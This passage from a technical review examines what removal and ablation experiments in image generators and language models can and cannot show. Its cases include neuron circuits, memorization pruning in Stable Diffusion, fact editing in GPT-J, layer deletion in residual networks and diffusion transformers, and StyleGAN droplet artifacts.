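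However, removing one task's neurons could also harm other tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, another of the models, removing a task's own neurons eliminated all accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of the accuracy on three other tasks. Removing a different task's neurons still reduced accuracy on these four tasks by 26% to 31% on average. Removing the neuron circuit for naming the recipient had no effect on that task. The neuron circuits also left out most of what the models used on any single example, covering a median of about 4% of the neurons that the scoring had selected for it, compared with 78% to 89% for the circuits of heads and blocks.

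An experimenter can use the same design on a generator. After finding 20 channels for trees, they can run the same search to find 20 each for windows, doors and sky, then remove each of the four sets in turn and measure how many trees disappear. If removing the window channels eliminates nearly as many trees as removing the tree channels, the search has probably found channels that the generator uses for every object.

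### Blocked route or lost content

Even a highly specific removal can leave the content in the network and only stop a particular input from producing it. Hintersdorf and colleagues used NeMo to find, for each caption, a few neurons whose removal stopped Stable Diffusion 1.4 from copying training pictures. It was unclear whether the removal erased the pictures from the network or only stopped the captions from triggering them.

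*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026), a paper co-written by some of NeMo's inventors, tested this on 500 captions of memorized pictures. The researchers pruned the network with NeMo or with a second method based on Wanda, a technique for shrinking language models. Like *ConceptPrune*, the second method ranks weights by their size and the strength of their input. The researchers then looked for other *text embeddings* that would bring the pictures back. A text embedding is the list of numbers that the generator normally computes from a prompt, but the ones they found needn't correspond to any words a user could type.

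They generated ten pictures per embedding and counted a training picture as memorized if at least one of the ten was a near copy. The memorization rate is the share of training pictures for which this happened:

| Network and pictures | Original captions | Other text embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, memorized pictures | 0.98 | (not reported) |
| After NeMo, memorized pictures | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| After the Wanda-based method, memorized pictures | 0.00 | 0.72 |
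| Intact, pictures not memorized | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With the original captions, both methods seem to have removed most or all of the copies. With the other embeddings, the model again produced nearly all of the pictures after NeMo, and almost three quarters after the Wanda-based method. Stable Diffusion 2.0 gave similar results on a smaller set of pictures, where the rate rose from 0.06 to 1.00 after NeMo and from 0.00 to 0.53 after the Wanda-based method.

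An embedding fitted to a picture might itself contain the picture, in which case producing a copy would not show that the network still stores it. The last row of the table addresses this possibility, because the same amount of searching never produced a copy of a picture that the network hadn't memorized. (Elsewhere the paper gives 0.02 for this control, which hardly changes the comparison.) Reproducing an arbitrary picture took more than ten times as much searching. The embeddings did carry some information, since the average similarity to the target rose from 0.17 to 0.48 for pictures that the network hadn't memorized, though a near copy needs more than 0.7. The network must have supplied most of what turned a vague resemblance into a copy, but not necessarily all of it.

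Kowalczuk and colleagues also tried an existing method for bringing back erased *concepts*, and it failed to regenerate the memorized pictures after pruning. Someone who had used only that method might have concluded that the pictures were gone. The strength of the evidence that something has been erased therefore depends on how thoroughly researchers have tried to recover it. Likewise, Nguyen and colleagues zeroed 0.1% of the weights to erase churches and parachutes, but low recognition after one kind of prompt doesn't show that the network can no longer draw them.

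Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorization isn't local, meaning that no small set of weights holds a given picture. One of their arguments is that the two pruning methods pick different weights for the same picture. The choices differ partly because NeMo searches only the value layers of cross-attention, while the Wanda-based method searches only feed-forward layers.

Their stronger evidence comes from 100 embeddings that all triggered the same memorized picture. They ran both methods on each embedding and measured the overlap between the selected weights as intersection over union. For the Wanda-based method, the overlap stayed below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the others. These high figures are partly an artifact, because the researchers counted a layer as perfect agreement when NeMo selected nothing there. Two triggers for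 the same picture generally produced about as much overlap as captions for different pictures.

The selected weights seem to depend on the trigger at least as much as on the picture. This is good evidence that they aren't where the picture is stored, although it comes from a single picture. A small set of weights elsewhere could still store it, because neither method searches the convolutional layers. The researchers found that activity varied greatly between triggers in every kind of layer, but different activity can still pass through the same important weights. They also retrained all the weights to stop the copying, which lowered the memorization rate under new embeddings to 0.02. This shows that changing the whole network is enough, but a smaller change might also work.

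NeMo did find the neurons that the original captions depend on. In the new experiment, pruning them lowered the memorization rate with those captions from 0.98 to 0.20. Hintersdorf and colleagues had themselves suggested that the neurons trigger the copying while other layers carry it out. The result helps explain how a caption leads to a copied picture. But pruning these neurons isn't enough for a company that wants to publish the weights without the pictures, because anyone with the weights can supply an embedding directly.

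### Where to look and where to repair

In *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix*, Wu and Summa (2026) compared three places in a model that are often assumed to be the same: where a fault is visible, where removal does the most damage, and where a repair works. They used prompts such as "a blue pizza", which image generators often draw in the wrong colour. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL, both of which are U-Nets, with encoder blocks that shrink the feature maps and decoder blocks that enlarge them again.

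To find where the difficulty with unusual combinations appears, the researchers compared 216 pairs of prompts, each with a common combination, such as a black cat, and an unusual one, such as a glass cat. For each prompt, they measured how much of the attention to the describing word falls on the region that attends most to the object. In both models, this share was higher for common combinations by the widest margin in a deep encoder block called D2.

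For the removal, they *flattened* all the cross-attention in one block, so that every position in the picture gave equal attention to every word. As with zeroed attention scores, the prompt can still affect the picture. They also tried a repair, which strengthened the attention to the describing word at the object's position. In both cases, they measured the *colour hit rate*, the share of the object's pixels whose colour is close to the one in the prompt. They had a target colour for 52 of the unusual prompts, and generated each with three random seeds for the flattening and five for the repair. Some of the average changes in the hit rate were:

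| Model | Block | Flattening | Strengthening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | D0 (early encoder) | −0.220* | −0.003 |
| | D1 (early encoder) | −0.173* | −0.004 |
| | D2 (deep encoder) | +0.058 | +0.002 |
| | U1 (decoder) | +0.021 | +0.008 |
| SDXL | D1 (early encoder) | +0.020* | 0.000 |
| | D2 (deep encoder) | +0.005 | −0.001 |
| | U0 (decoder) | −0.134* | +0.006 |

The asterisks mark changes that remained statistically significant after correcting for testing several blocks in the same model. The averages use one value per prompt, so extra seeds don't count as extra prompts.

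Flattening did the most damage at a decoder block in SDXL but at the two earliest encoder blocks in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Flattening D2, where the difficulty was most visible, did not do the most damage in either model. A general claim that decoder blocks control colour, based on SDXL alone, would have been wrong for Stable Diffusion 1.5. In SDXL, U0 has 30 cross-attention layers, D2 has 20 and D1 has 4, so flattening U0 is a much larger intervention than flattening D1. This may partly explain the drop at U0, but it can't fully explain it, because flattening the 20 layers in D2 had no detectable effect.

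A lower colour hit rate doesn't show that the lost function was specific to colour. Wu and Summa used attention from the intact run to mark the object's position, then scored the same region in the altered picture. If flattening moves the pizza to the left or turns it into something else, the score falls even if the model handles colours as well as before. This is especially concerning in the early encoder blocks, where a disturbance can affect everything that follows. Scoring the object's position and identity separately would help distinguish these cases.

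The evidence for where to repair is much weaker. On average, strengthening helped most in the decoder, but no block's benefit was significant after the correction. In SDXL, the decoder did better than D2 by 0.0074 in a direct comparison (uncorrected p = 0.0028). The difference was similar in the other model but not significant. On a separate selection of only six prompts, the repair raised the hit rate by only 0.0272, with a p-value of 0.031, the lowest the test can give with six prompts.

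Another check by Wu and Summa makes it doubtful that the repair improves the drawing of coloured objects. On 220 other prompts in SDXL, they measured how far the colours moved towards the target. The shift was almost the same inside the object (0.155) as in the background (0.157), so strengthening the word "blue" may give the whole picture a slight blue tint. Wu and Summa provide fairly good evidence that the most visible place and the most damaging place can differ. They didn't find a repair that clearly worked, so they don't establish where a repair works.

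The comparison is easier for facts in a language model, because an editing method does work there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly, such as which country a university is in. They located each fact by *causal tracing*, the noise-based restoration test that Li and Janson later improved. Then they edited the weights of one layer to make the model give a new, false answer, and repeated this at several layers.

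At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. If editing worked best where the fact is located, the correlation should be positive. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

These numbers are less dramatic than they look because the edits succeeded almost everywhere. The average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for the tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and strengthening facts, used other editing methods, and repeated the main analysis with zeroing instead of tracing. Across the editing tasks and methods, the tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. Their tests cover only short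 factual sentences and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, so a fact can be changed in many layers, including ones where the unedited model doesn't store it. This weakens a common argument for localization, because if editing works in almost any layer, its success in the suspected layer is hardly evidence that the fact was stored there. The repair in *GAN Dissection* at least partly avoids this problem, since Bau and colleagues also zeroed random channels and the pictures didn't improve. An engineer who only wants a better generator can ignore the question of location and test repairs in several places.

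### Tests that strengthen a positive reading

**Restoring the part.** Putting a zeroed channel back into an otherwise intact network brings the old picture back by definition, so it shows only that the experiment was reversible. A more useful test restores the channel while other parts are still missing. Suppose the experimenter zeroes 100 channels and then restores the 20 suspected tree channels. With m for the share of tree pixels, the fraction of the loss that returns is

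(m_restored − m_damaged) / (m_intact − m_damaged)

This fraction has the same form as the score that Hase and colleagues used for facts. If trees cover 20% of the intact picture, 4% after the damage and 16% after the restoration, the fraction is (16 − 4)/(20 − 4) = 0.75. The control is to restore 20 random channels from the same 100. A high fraction shows that the channels carry enough information about trees for the later layers to draw them, but it doesn't show that the channels compute that information. In the last few layers, restoring enough channels would bring back almost anything, because the picture is nearly finished there.

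The experimenter can also copy the channels' values from a picture with trees into one without. Bau and colleagues did a simpler version of this when they forced door channels on. If trees appear in sensible places and copying random channels doesn't produce them, general damage is an unlikely explanation, because a broken network probably wouldn't draw good trees. But the channels could still be triggering knowledge that other layers store. Similarly, activating the neurons that NeMo finds might produce a memorized picture even if those neurons don't contain it. Insertion is therefore good evidence that the channels can produce trees, but much weaker evidence that they store the knowledge of how to draw them.

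Kowalczuk and colleagues recommend testing a removal with many different inputs, not only the original captions. For trees, these could include prompts for oaks, an orchard or a forest path. With a diffusion model, the experimenter can also start from a noisy photograph of trees instead of pure noise. If some of these inputs still produce trees, the removal has only stopped other inputs from producing them. If none do, that supports the claim that the content is lost, though an untested input may still recover it.

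**Looking for a double dissociation.** A *double dissociation* consists of two removals with opposite effects. Removing set A damages trees and largely spares windows, while removing set B damages windows and largely spares trees. It is more convincing than either result alone, because one of the two properties may simply be more fragile. In the following invented example, both experiments give the same result for set A:

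| | Loss of trees | Loss of windows |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: remove A | 12 points | 1 point |
| First experiment: remove B | 3 points | 0 points |
| Second experiment: remove A | 12 points | 1 point |
| Second experiment: remove B | 2 points | 9 points |

In the first experiment, removing set A may just do more general damage than removing set B, and trees may suffer from any damage before windows do. The second experiment rules this out. If the amount of general damage alone determined both losses, and neither loss shrank as damage grew, then A would have to do more damage than B, because removing A causes the larger loss of trees. But B would also have to do more damage than A, because removing B causes the larger loss of windows, and these can't both be true.

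The single-neuron circuits in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* come close to this pattern for several tasks at once. The evidence is incomplete because the specificity gap averages over the other tasks, which could hide a pair of tasks that depend on the same neurons. The two sets of science questions are the most likely pair, since their circuits overlap noticeably.

A double dissociation shows that two removals don't differ only in how much damage they do, but they could still do different kinds of damage that aren't specific to any object. Removing set A might blur fine texture, which would damage trees, and removing set B might distort straight lines, which would damage windows, although neither set is devoted to either object. In the processor, one transistor that stops only Donkey Kong and another that stops only Space Invaders would form a perfect double dissociation, although neither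 has anything to do with games. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* describes an imaginary researcher who examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She correctly works out that the video card is necessary for the display and the hard disk for other functions, but this doesn't tell her how the computer works.

The choice of the second property therefore matters. Grass is a better comparison for trees than windows are, because trees and grass both need fine green texture, and most kinds of general damage should affect them together. If zeroing one set of channels removes the trees and leaves the grass, and zeroing another does the reverse, a loss of texture or of green can't easily explain both results.

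## Why removal does not measure the effect of an architecture

Suppose 20 channels pass all of these tests, and the experimenter is confident that they draw the trees in one trained generator. A generator designed without those channels might still draw just as many trees, because its other channels could have learned to draw them.

### The two effects side by side

Let M(W) be the average output property of a generator with weights W, such as the share of its pixels that show trees. Training the full design from random seed *s* produces the weights W_s. Setting the component's weights to zero turns these into W_s∖c. Training the smaller design, which never had the component, produces different weights, V_s. The removal effect in one trained network is

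Δ_s = M(W_s∖c) − M(W_s)

and the architecture effect is

A = E_s[M(V_s)] − E_s[M(W_s)]

where E_s means the average over training runs. The two networks in Δ_s have identical weights apart from the component. The networks in A may not have a single weight in common. Adding and subtracting the damaged network connects the two effects:

A = E_s[Δ_s] + E_s[M(V_s) − M(W_s∖c)]

The last average is the *refitting term*. It compares networks trained without the component to networks that lost it after training. A removal experiment can't measure this term, because the experimenter never trains V_s. One trained generator also provides only one Δ_s, not the average over runs.

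The refitting term can be very large. In *Stimulative Training of Residual Networks*, Ye, Tang and colleagues (2022) studied ResNets, which are image classifiers built from blocks with skip connections. When they cut a trained ResNet-56 down to the size of a ResNet-32, it classified 46.80% of the test images correctly, while a ResNet-32 that they trained by itself reached 92.63%. The two networks have the same design, so the refitting term is nearly 46 percentage points.

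A network with two filters shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose the output should equal x_1 + x_2, where x_1 and x_2 are the filters' values, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and with correlation ρ. The trained network gives both a weight of 1 and makes no error. Removing x_1 without retraining leaves an error of x_1, so the mean squared error is 1. If the network is instead trained without x_1 from the start, x_2 gets a weight of 1 + ρ, because x_1 can be partly predicted from x_2. The mean squared error is then 1 − ρ², or 0.19 if ρ = 0.9. In that case, about four-fifths of the error after removal comes from keeping the weight that x_2 had when both filters were present.

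Retraining can only help in this example, because the smaller design can represent the damaged network. The same would be true of any network if training always found the lowest possible loss and the experimenter measured that loss. In practice, training may not find the lowest loss, and the output property being measured is usually something else, such as the area of trees, so the refitting term can be positive or negative.

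### Four combinations

In this invented example, a text-to-image generator draws the object in the prompt in 80% of its pictures. Each cell gives the percentage after removing a component from the trained generator, then the percentage for generators trained without it:

| | Small architecture effect | Large architecture effect |
|---|---|---|
| Large removal effect | 30% after removal, 79% if trained without it. One attention layer brings in the prompt, but other attention layers learn to do so if it was never there. | 10% after removal, 12% if trained without it. The component is the only route from the prompt to the picture. |
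| Small removal effect | 79% after removal, 80% if trained without it. The component's output hardly varies, and later layers make little use of it. | 78% after removal, 50% if trained without it. The component helps training to get started, and other parts have taken over its work by the end. |

Someone who has only the trained generator sees 30% or 10% in the top row and 79% or 78% in the bottom row, and cannot tell from either pair which column the component belongs in.

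DETR's encoder seems to belong in the upper left, since performance fell only a little when the encoder was left out before training but fell a lot when it was damaged afterwards. The change to the discriminator in *GAN Dissection* is an extreme case of the lower right, because the finished generator contains no discriminator to remove.

### Needed in training, dispensable afterwards

Experiments on class selectivity, the tendency of a unit to respond mainly to one class of picture, suggest that something similar can happen inside a single network. *Selectivity considered harmful* points out that zeroing a unit tests a network whose training took that unit's presence for granted, so it can't show whether the network needed to *learn* selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) repeats the argument. Leavitt and Morcos instead changed the training objective:

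loss = classification loss − α · (average selectivity)

A negative α penalizes selectivity. Such a penalty raised the accuracy of a ResNet18 on a small version of ImageNet by more than 2 points. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, a penalty reduced selectivity to about a twentieth of its usual level, and accuracy fell by only about 2 points.

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* varied when the penalty began in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and applied a much stronger penalty (α = −20) to the early and middle layers. When the penalty applied from the start, accuracy was clearly lower throughout training. When it began after one pass through the training images, or at any time up to the fifth pass, the network did about as well as without it. In fully trained networks, zeroing the most selective channels of those layers did less damage than zeroing random ones.

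The experiment is good evidence that timing matters, but it is less conclusive about selectivity. A strong penalty could also disturb a network that has barely begun to learn in ways unrelated to selectivity, and with a weak penalty (α = −1) the starting time made little difference. When the researchers lifted the penalty after the first few passes, the network slowly recovered over more than 20 further passes. They changed the objective, not the architecture, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism in the lower-right cell but does not measure an effect of architecture.

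### Deleting layers from residual networks

Researchers have drawn conclusions about a whole family of architectures by removing layers. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) trained two classifiers on CIFAR-10: a 15-layer VGG network, in which each layer feeds only the next, and a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks. They deleted one layer or block at a time, without retraining. Deleting any layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting a block of the residual network made no noticeable difference, except for a modest loss of accuracy at the blocks that shrink the feature maps.

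To explain this, they wrote out everything that a residual network adds up. With two blocks, the output is

y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))

In a residual network with two blocks, the signal can pass through both, either one, or neither, which makes four paths. Such a network with *n* blocks has 2^n paths, and deleting one block leaves half of them. VGG has only one path, and deleting a layer breaks it.

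Veit and colleagues also deleted many blocks at once and found that errors increased gradually. With 10 of the 54 blocks deleted, the network still misclassified only about 20% of the pictures, although just one path in 1,024 remained. The paper gives this fraction as roughly one in a million, but 2^44 divided by 2^54 is 1/1,024. An *ensemble*, a group of networks that vote on the answer, also gets worse gradually as it loses members. Veit and colleagues concluded that a residual network behaves like an ensemble of shallower networks.

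*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) later reported a similar pattern in transformers that predict text. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other layer made the predictions very slightly worse.

The comparison between VGG and the residual network gives some evidence about design, because the researchers trained a network of each kind. But they compared how well each trained network keeps its accuracy when parts of it are deleted. The two networks also differ in depth, so skip connections may not account for the whole difference. The experiment also doesn't show how accurate the residual network would have been if it had been trained without some of its blocks.

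Chang, Meng and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View*, explain the same deletions without an ensemble. They treat the layers as successive moments in a gradual process:

Y_{j+1} = Y_j + h · F(Y_j)

Here Y_j is the set of feature maps entering block *j*, and *h* is the size of the step. If the process has a fixed duration T and the network has *d* blocks, then h = T/d, so a deeper network takes smaller steps. Deleting a block removes one term h · F(Y_j), which does little damage if the term is small. In a trained ResNet-110, the blocks' outputs were tiny compared with their inputs, except in the first block of each stage (a group of blocks that work at the same resolution). The average size of a block's output was also roughly inversely proportional to the number of blocks.

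A simplified network helps to compare the two explanations. Suppose each block adds *h* times its input to that input, and so multiplies the signal by 1 + h. With *n* blocks, the signal grows by a factor of

(1 + h)^n = 1 + n·h + [n(n − 1)/2]·h² + … + h^n

The term with hᵏ collects all the paths through exactly k blocks. Deleting a block always removes half of the paths, but it divides the output by 1 + h, so the output falls by half if h = 1 and by only 2% if h = 0.02. The number of paths alone therefore doesn't predict the damage. It also can't explain why the first block of a stage matters more than the others, because every block lies on half of the paths. The size of each block's output can explain both the amount of damage and the importance of the first block, although later layers may sometimes depend heavily on a small signal.

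Both explanations fit the finding that single deletions do little harm. One describes many shallow networks that barely depend on each other, and the other describes a single gradual computation. The deletion result alone doesn't establish which description, if either, explains why residual networks work well.

A small effect from deleting one block doesn't show that a deeper network's extra blocks are useless. Chang and colleagues trained residual networks of several depths. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 7.74% with 15 blocks and 6.47% with 60. The 45 extra blocks lowered the error rate by 1.27 percentage points, or less than 0.03 points per block. Even if every extra block contributed equally, deleting one would barely change the error rate.

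### The same architecture after different training

Ye and colleagues kept the architecture and changed only the training. At each step, their method picks a smaller network at random by skipping the last few blocks of a stage. It then penalizes any difference between the smaller network's predictions and the full network's. They compared this with ordinary training on MobileNetV3, a compact classifier with skip connections, using small photographs in 100 classes:

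| | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the full network | 77.39% | 81.07% |
| Average accuracy of the smaller networks inside it | 55.26% | 80.01% |
| Accuracy lost by deleting four layers | from under 5 to over 35 points | at most 3 points |

The architecture alone therefore does not determine whether a network keeps working after layers are deleted. An experimenter who deletes layers from one network and finds it robust may be attributing to skip connections an effect of the training method. Skip connections may still make such robustness possible, so the comparison does not refute the finding of Veit and colleagues, but it does show that skip connections do not guarantee robustness.

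Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, came closer to measuring removal and architecture effects in the same design. Instead of zeroing a block in a trained ResNet-152, they reset it to the random weights it had before training. They also trained networks in which every block except the first of each stage was either missing or frozen at its random starting weights. These are the test errors:

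| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 8.54% | 31.74% |
| One block reset (average over blocks) | 8.74% | 32.42% |
| Trained with the blocks frozen | 9.17% | 35.75% |
| Trained without the blocks | 9.23% | 41.50% |

Resetting a single block has little effect on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Training a smaller design that lacks nearly all of the blocks lowers performance by only 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 but by almost 10 on ImageNet, a difference that the single resets don't predict. However, those resets disable only one block at a time. When Zhang and colleagues simultaneously reset all the blocks missing from the smaller design in a network trained on CIFAR-10, the network performed badly. If that set of blocks is the component in both experiments, CIFAR-10 belongs in the upper-left cell, with a large removal effect and a small architecture effect.

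The frozen blocks show how much the rest of a network can adapt to a component. They were never trained, yet including them lowered the error on ImageNet by almost 6 points, evidently because the trained layers had adapted to use them. The smaller ResNet-50 had a higher error with frozen blocks (44.36%) than without them (41.50%), so this kind of adaptation doesn't always help.

### Rankings that change with further training

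Engineers shorten diffusion transformers by deleting some of the layers and then training the rest further. Many choose which layers to delete by the immediate effect of removing them. *Amber-Image* (2026), for example, scores 58 of the 60 layers of a diffusion transformer by how much bypassing each one harms the result, reduces the network to 30 layers, and then trains it further.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *TinyFusion*, tested whether low immediate damage leads to good pictures after further training. They removed 14 of the 28 layers of DiT-XL, a diffusion transformer that Peebles and Xie had introduced, in 100,000 random ways. They measured the network's training loss after each removal, and then trained a few of the shortened networks for another 100,000 steps. They did the same with layers chosen by other methods:

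| How they chose the layers | Loss right after removal | FID after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss among the random choices | 0.20 | 20.69 |
| ShortGPT (compares each layer's input with its output) | 0.20 | 22.28 |
| Least damage in a sensitivity test | 0.21 | 21.15 |
| Flux-Lite (also compares input with output) | 0.85 | 25.92 |
| TinyFusion's learned choice | 0.98 | 5.73 |
| Median loss among the random choices | 0.99 | 6.45 |
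| First and last layers kept, others thinned evenly | 1.28 | 7.43 |
| Highest loss among the random choices | 37.69 | training failed |

The four choices with the lowest loss after removal ended up with the four worst FIDs. The most damaged network couldn't be trained at all, but among the others, the loss right after removal was a poor predictor of final FID.

TinyFusion instead looks for *recoverability*. For a choice *k* of layers to keep, this is the lowest loss that further training could reach:

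R(k) = min_U E_x[L(x; W + U, k)]

Here L is the loss on a training example *x*, and U is the change that further training makes to the weights W. A ranking by immediate damage uses the same expression with U fixed at zero. Finding the best U for all 40 million possible choices would take far too much computation. Fang and colleagues therefore train a small set of adjustable weights alongside the probability of keeping each layer, so that choices that recover well become more likely.

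The table reports only one network per method, so small differences in FID may be chance. The gap between about 6 and more than 20 is harder to attribute to chance. These figures still don't measure the effect of the architecture, because the shortened networks inherited weights from a 28-layer network trained for 7 million steps, and the main results include no 14-layer network of the same width trained from scratch. Recoverability lies somewhere between the effect of removal and the effect of the architecture, since the remaining weights can adapt but start from values learned alongside the deleted layers.

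Rankings also change in other kinds of network. *SimDiff* (2026) compares two ways of choosing 12 layers to delete from an 8-billion-parameter language model. The one that gave the better model immediately after deletion gave the worse model after about two hours of further training. *Rethinking Depth Pruning for Vision Transformers* (2026) ranks different types of layer separately because they don't recover equally well. With 10 layers deleted from one classifier, its full method reached 81.8% accuracy, compared with 78.9% when a single measure ranked all the layers together.

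Sometimes a network needs very little retraining to recover most of its accuracy after parts are removed. In *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026), researchers deleted 40 of the 80 sublayers of an image network and retrained only the final classification layer. Across 12 image datasets, the network kept a median of 98.0% of its original accuracy. Much of the information needed to classify the images must have survived the deletion, even where the old classification layer could no longer use it.

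### Layers that something simpler can replace

A model can depend on a layer that is easy to replace. Suppose a layer always doubles its input. Deleting it halves the signal that later layers receive, which could ruin the picture, but multiplying by 2 would replace it perfectly. The layer would therefore seem important if we measured the immediate damage from deleting it, but dispensable if we tested whether something simpler could replace it.

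Ma, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Pluggable Pruning with Contiguous Layer Distillation for Diffusion Transformers*, use replaceability to shorten Qwen-Image, a generator with 60 layers. For each layer T_i, they fit a matrix W_i so that

x + W_i · x ≈ T_i(x)

on the values that the layer normally receives. They then look for runs of neighbouring layers that these linear substitutes imitate well. Runs are a sensible target because deleting two or three neighbouring layers had done less harm than deleting the same number from scattered places.

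They deleted 25 layers and trained the rest to imitate the original network, a procedure known as *distillation*. When they chose the layers by a sensitivity score, the average over three tests was 0.706, compared with 0.894 for the intact generator. Choosing by replaceability raised it to 0.761. (The text gives 0.731 for the sensitivity score, but the three individual results support the lower figure. Replaceability does better either way.)

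Changing the distillation raised the average further, from 0.761 to 0.848, a larger gain than came from choosing better layers. The original procedure trained each remaining layer on the output of the shortened layers before it, including their errors, while the new one used values from the intact network. How dispensable a layer appears therefore depends partly on how the engineers train the others after deleting it, which a ranking by immediate damage does not measure.

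### What a removal can contribute to a claim about design

Removal experiments are still useful for deciding which designs to compare. Bypassing each of FLUX's 57 blocks takes far less computation than training 57 versions of FLUX. If removing a block spoils the lettering on signs, that block is a reasonable candidate for training a version without it and comparing the two models. However, removal experiments will miss parts that matter only during training.

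Removing a component also puts an upper limit on how much the trained network depends on it. If legible signs fall from 60% of the pictures to 58%, the component's presence accounts for about 2 points on those prompts, within measurement error. The component may have been contributing more if another part compensated for its removal, but this network produces legible signs almost as often without it.

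The same result shows that the smaller design can perform that well, because the damaged generator is itself a network without the component, and it produces legible signs in 58% of its pictures. Training the smaller design from scratch may or may not find weights that do as well. If legible signs fell to 20%, that would not show that the smaller design is limited to 20%, because some other set of weights might still let it produce legible signs reliably.

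An experimenter who wants to base a claim about a design on a large removal effect has to predict what retraining will show. Suppose that bypassing a block reduces the share of legible signs from 60% to 20%, and the experimenter suspects that any generator of this design needs such a block for lettering. Generators trained without it should then produce far fewer legible signs. The experimenter trains five generators with the block and five without, and they average 60% and 58% legible signs. If individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points, so the data are compatible with no loss and rule out a loss close to 40 points. Generators of this design can therefore learn lettering without the block, although the original generator still depends on it.

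## Testing architectural explanations by retraining

Researchers have attributed droplets in StyleGAN's pictures, errors in the finest detail of GAN pictures, and the way diffusion models build pictures out of small neighbourhoods to the networks' architecture. Others have since trained new networks to test these explanations. The results support the explanation for the droplets and narrow the explanation for the errors in fine detail. Researchers still disagree about why diffusion models build pictures out of small neighbourhoods.

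### Droplets in StyleGAN

Karras and colleagues found that the droplet is present inside StyleGAN even when it is hard to see in the finished picture. It starts at a resolution of around 64×64, appears in every feature map from there on, and grows stronger at higher resolutions. The researchers found this puzzling because the discriminator should be able to detect such a regular flaw.

In their explanation, instance normalization erases information about how strong one feature map is relative to another. The generator can regain control over a map's strength by producing a tall spike at one spot. The spike dominates the map's standard deviation, so dividing by that standard deviation shrinks the rest of the map.

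A 64×64 map has 4,096 positions. Suppose its ordinary values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single spike of height *h* raises the standard deviation to about

√(1 + h²/4096)

With h = 64 this is 1.41, so normalization reduces the rest of the map to 71% of its strength. With h = 640 it is about 10, and the rest falls to 10%. The generator can reduce the rest of the map as far as necessary by varying the height of the spike.

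When Karras and colleagues removed the normalization step from the design, the droplets disappeared completely. FID improved slightly, but users could no longer control coarse and fine features separately. The final design therefore uses weight demodulation, and the droplets are absent there too. Their absence fits the spike explanation well, because a spike in a feature map can't change a divisor that the network computes from its weights. It doesn't prove that the generator was using the spikes to control signal strength, which Karras and colleagues present as a hypothesis.

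Zeroing "the droplet filters" in a trained StyleGAN would have been misleading. An experimenter might find an early channel that triggers the spikes and zero it. If the spikes had a height of 640, normalization would then make the rest of each map ten times as strong, which would probably ruin the picture. The rare pictures that StyleGAN generates without a droplet are badly corrupted, as this account predicts. The experimenter might wrongly conclude from the ruined picture that every face generator needs droplets.

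An experimenter could test the part of the hypothesis that retraining leaves open by recording each map's mean and standard deviation in the intact network, then erasing the spike but normalizing with the recorded values. If the spike matters only through these statistics, the droplet should vanish and the rest of the picture should stay intact. If the picture still breaks down, later layers must be using the spike in some other way.

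### Errors in the finest detail

Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad waves that carry large shapes to fine ones that carry sharp detail. Its *power spectrum* gives the strength of each frequency. In photographs, power keeps falling towards the highest frequencies, but in many GAN pictures it doesn't.

*Watch your Up-Convolution* (Durall, Keuper and Keuper, 2020) attributed the error to the layers that enlarge feature maps. It found the error in four GANs trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. All four used *transposed convolution*, which inserts zeros between the existing values and then applies a learned filter. Inserting zeros creates fine patterns. A flat row 1, 1, 1 becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which is a constant 0.5 plus an alternation between +0.5 and −0.5, the finest pattern that the row can hold.

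They also tested single enlarging layers in a small autoencoder, a network that shrinks a picture and then reconstructs it. Transposed convolution added too much fine detail, while interpolation, which fills the gaps from neighbouring values, left too little. They concluded that the common enlarging methods prevent generators from reproducing the spectrum of real pictures, regardless of the rest of the architecture.

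Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021), in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, tested this by changing only the last enlarging step. A 64×64 feature map can't hold the finest patterns of a 128×128 picture, so they reasoned that earlier layers weren't directly responsible. They trained three GANs (DCGAN, LSGAN and WGAN-GP) on CelebA at 128×128 pixels. For each GAN, they tried 13 versions of the last step with different scaling methods, filter sizes and numbers of layers, for a total of 39 experiments.

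All 15 versions with inserted zeros had the wrong spectrum. Of the 24 with interpolation, 22 avoided the error by the researchers' count, although they describe irregular results in three. They judged the spectra by eye, but they also ran an existing detector that uses the highest frequencies to recognize generated pictures. These are the results for versions with a single 5×5 layer after the scaling, in the order DCGAN, LSGAN, WGAN-GP:

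| Scaling in the last step | Generated pictures detected | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted zeros | 84.8%, 88.2%, 99.8% | 69.1, 60.3, 47.7 |
| Nearest neighbour (copies each value) | 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.1% | 87.5, 70.7, 48.7 |
| Bilinear (averages neighbouring values) | 0%, 0.1%, 0.2% | 84.7, 78.7, 52.2 |

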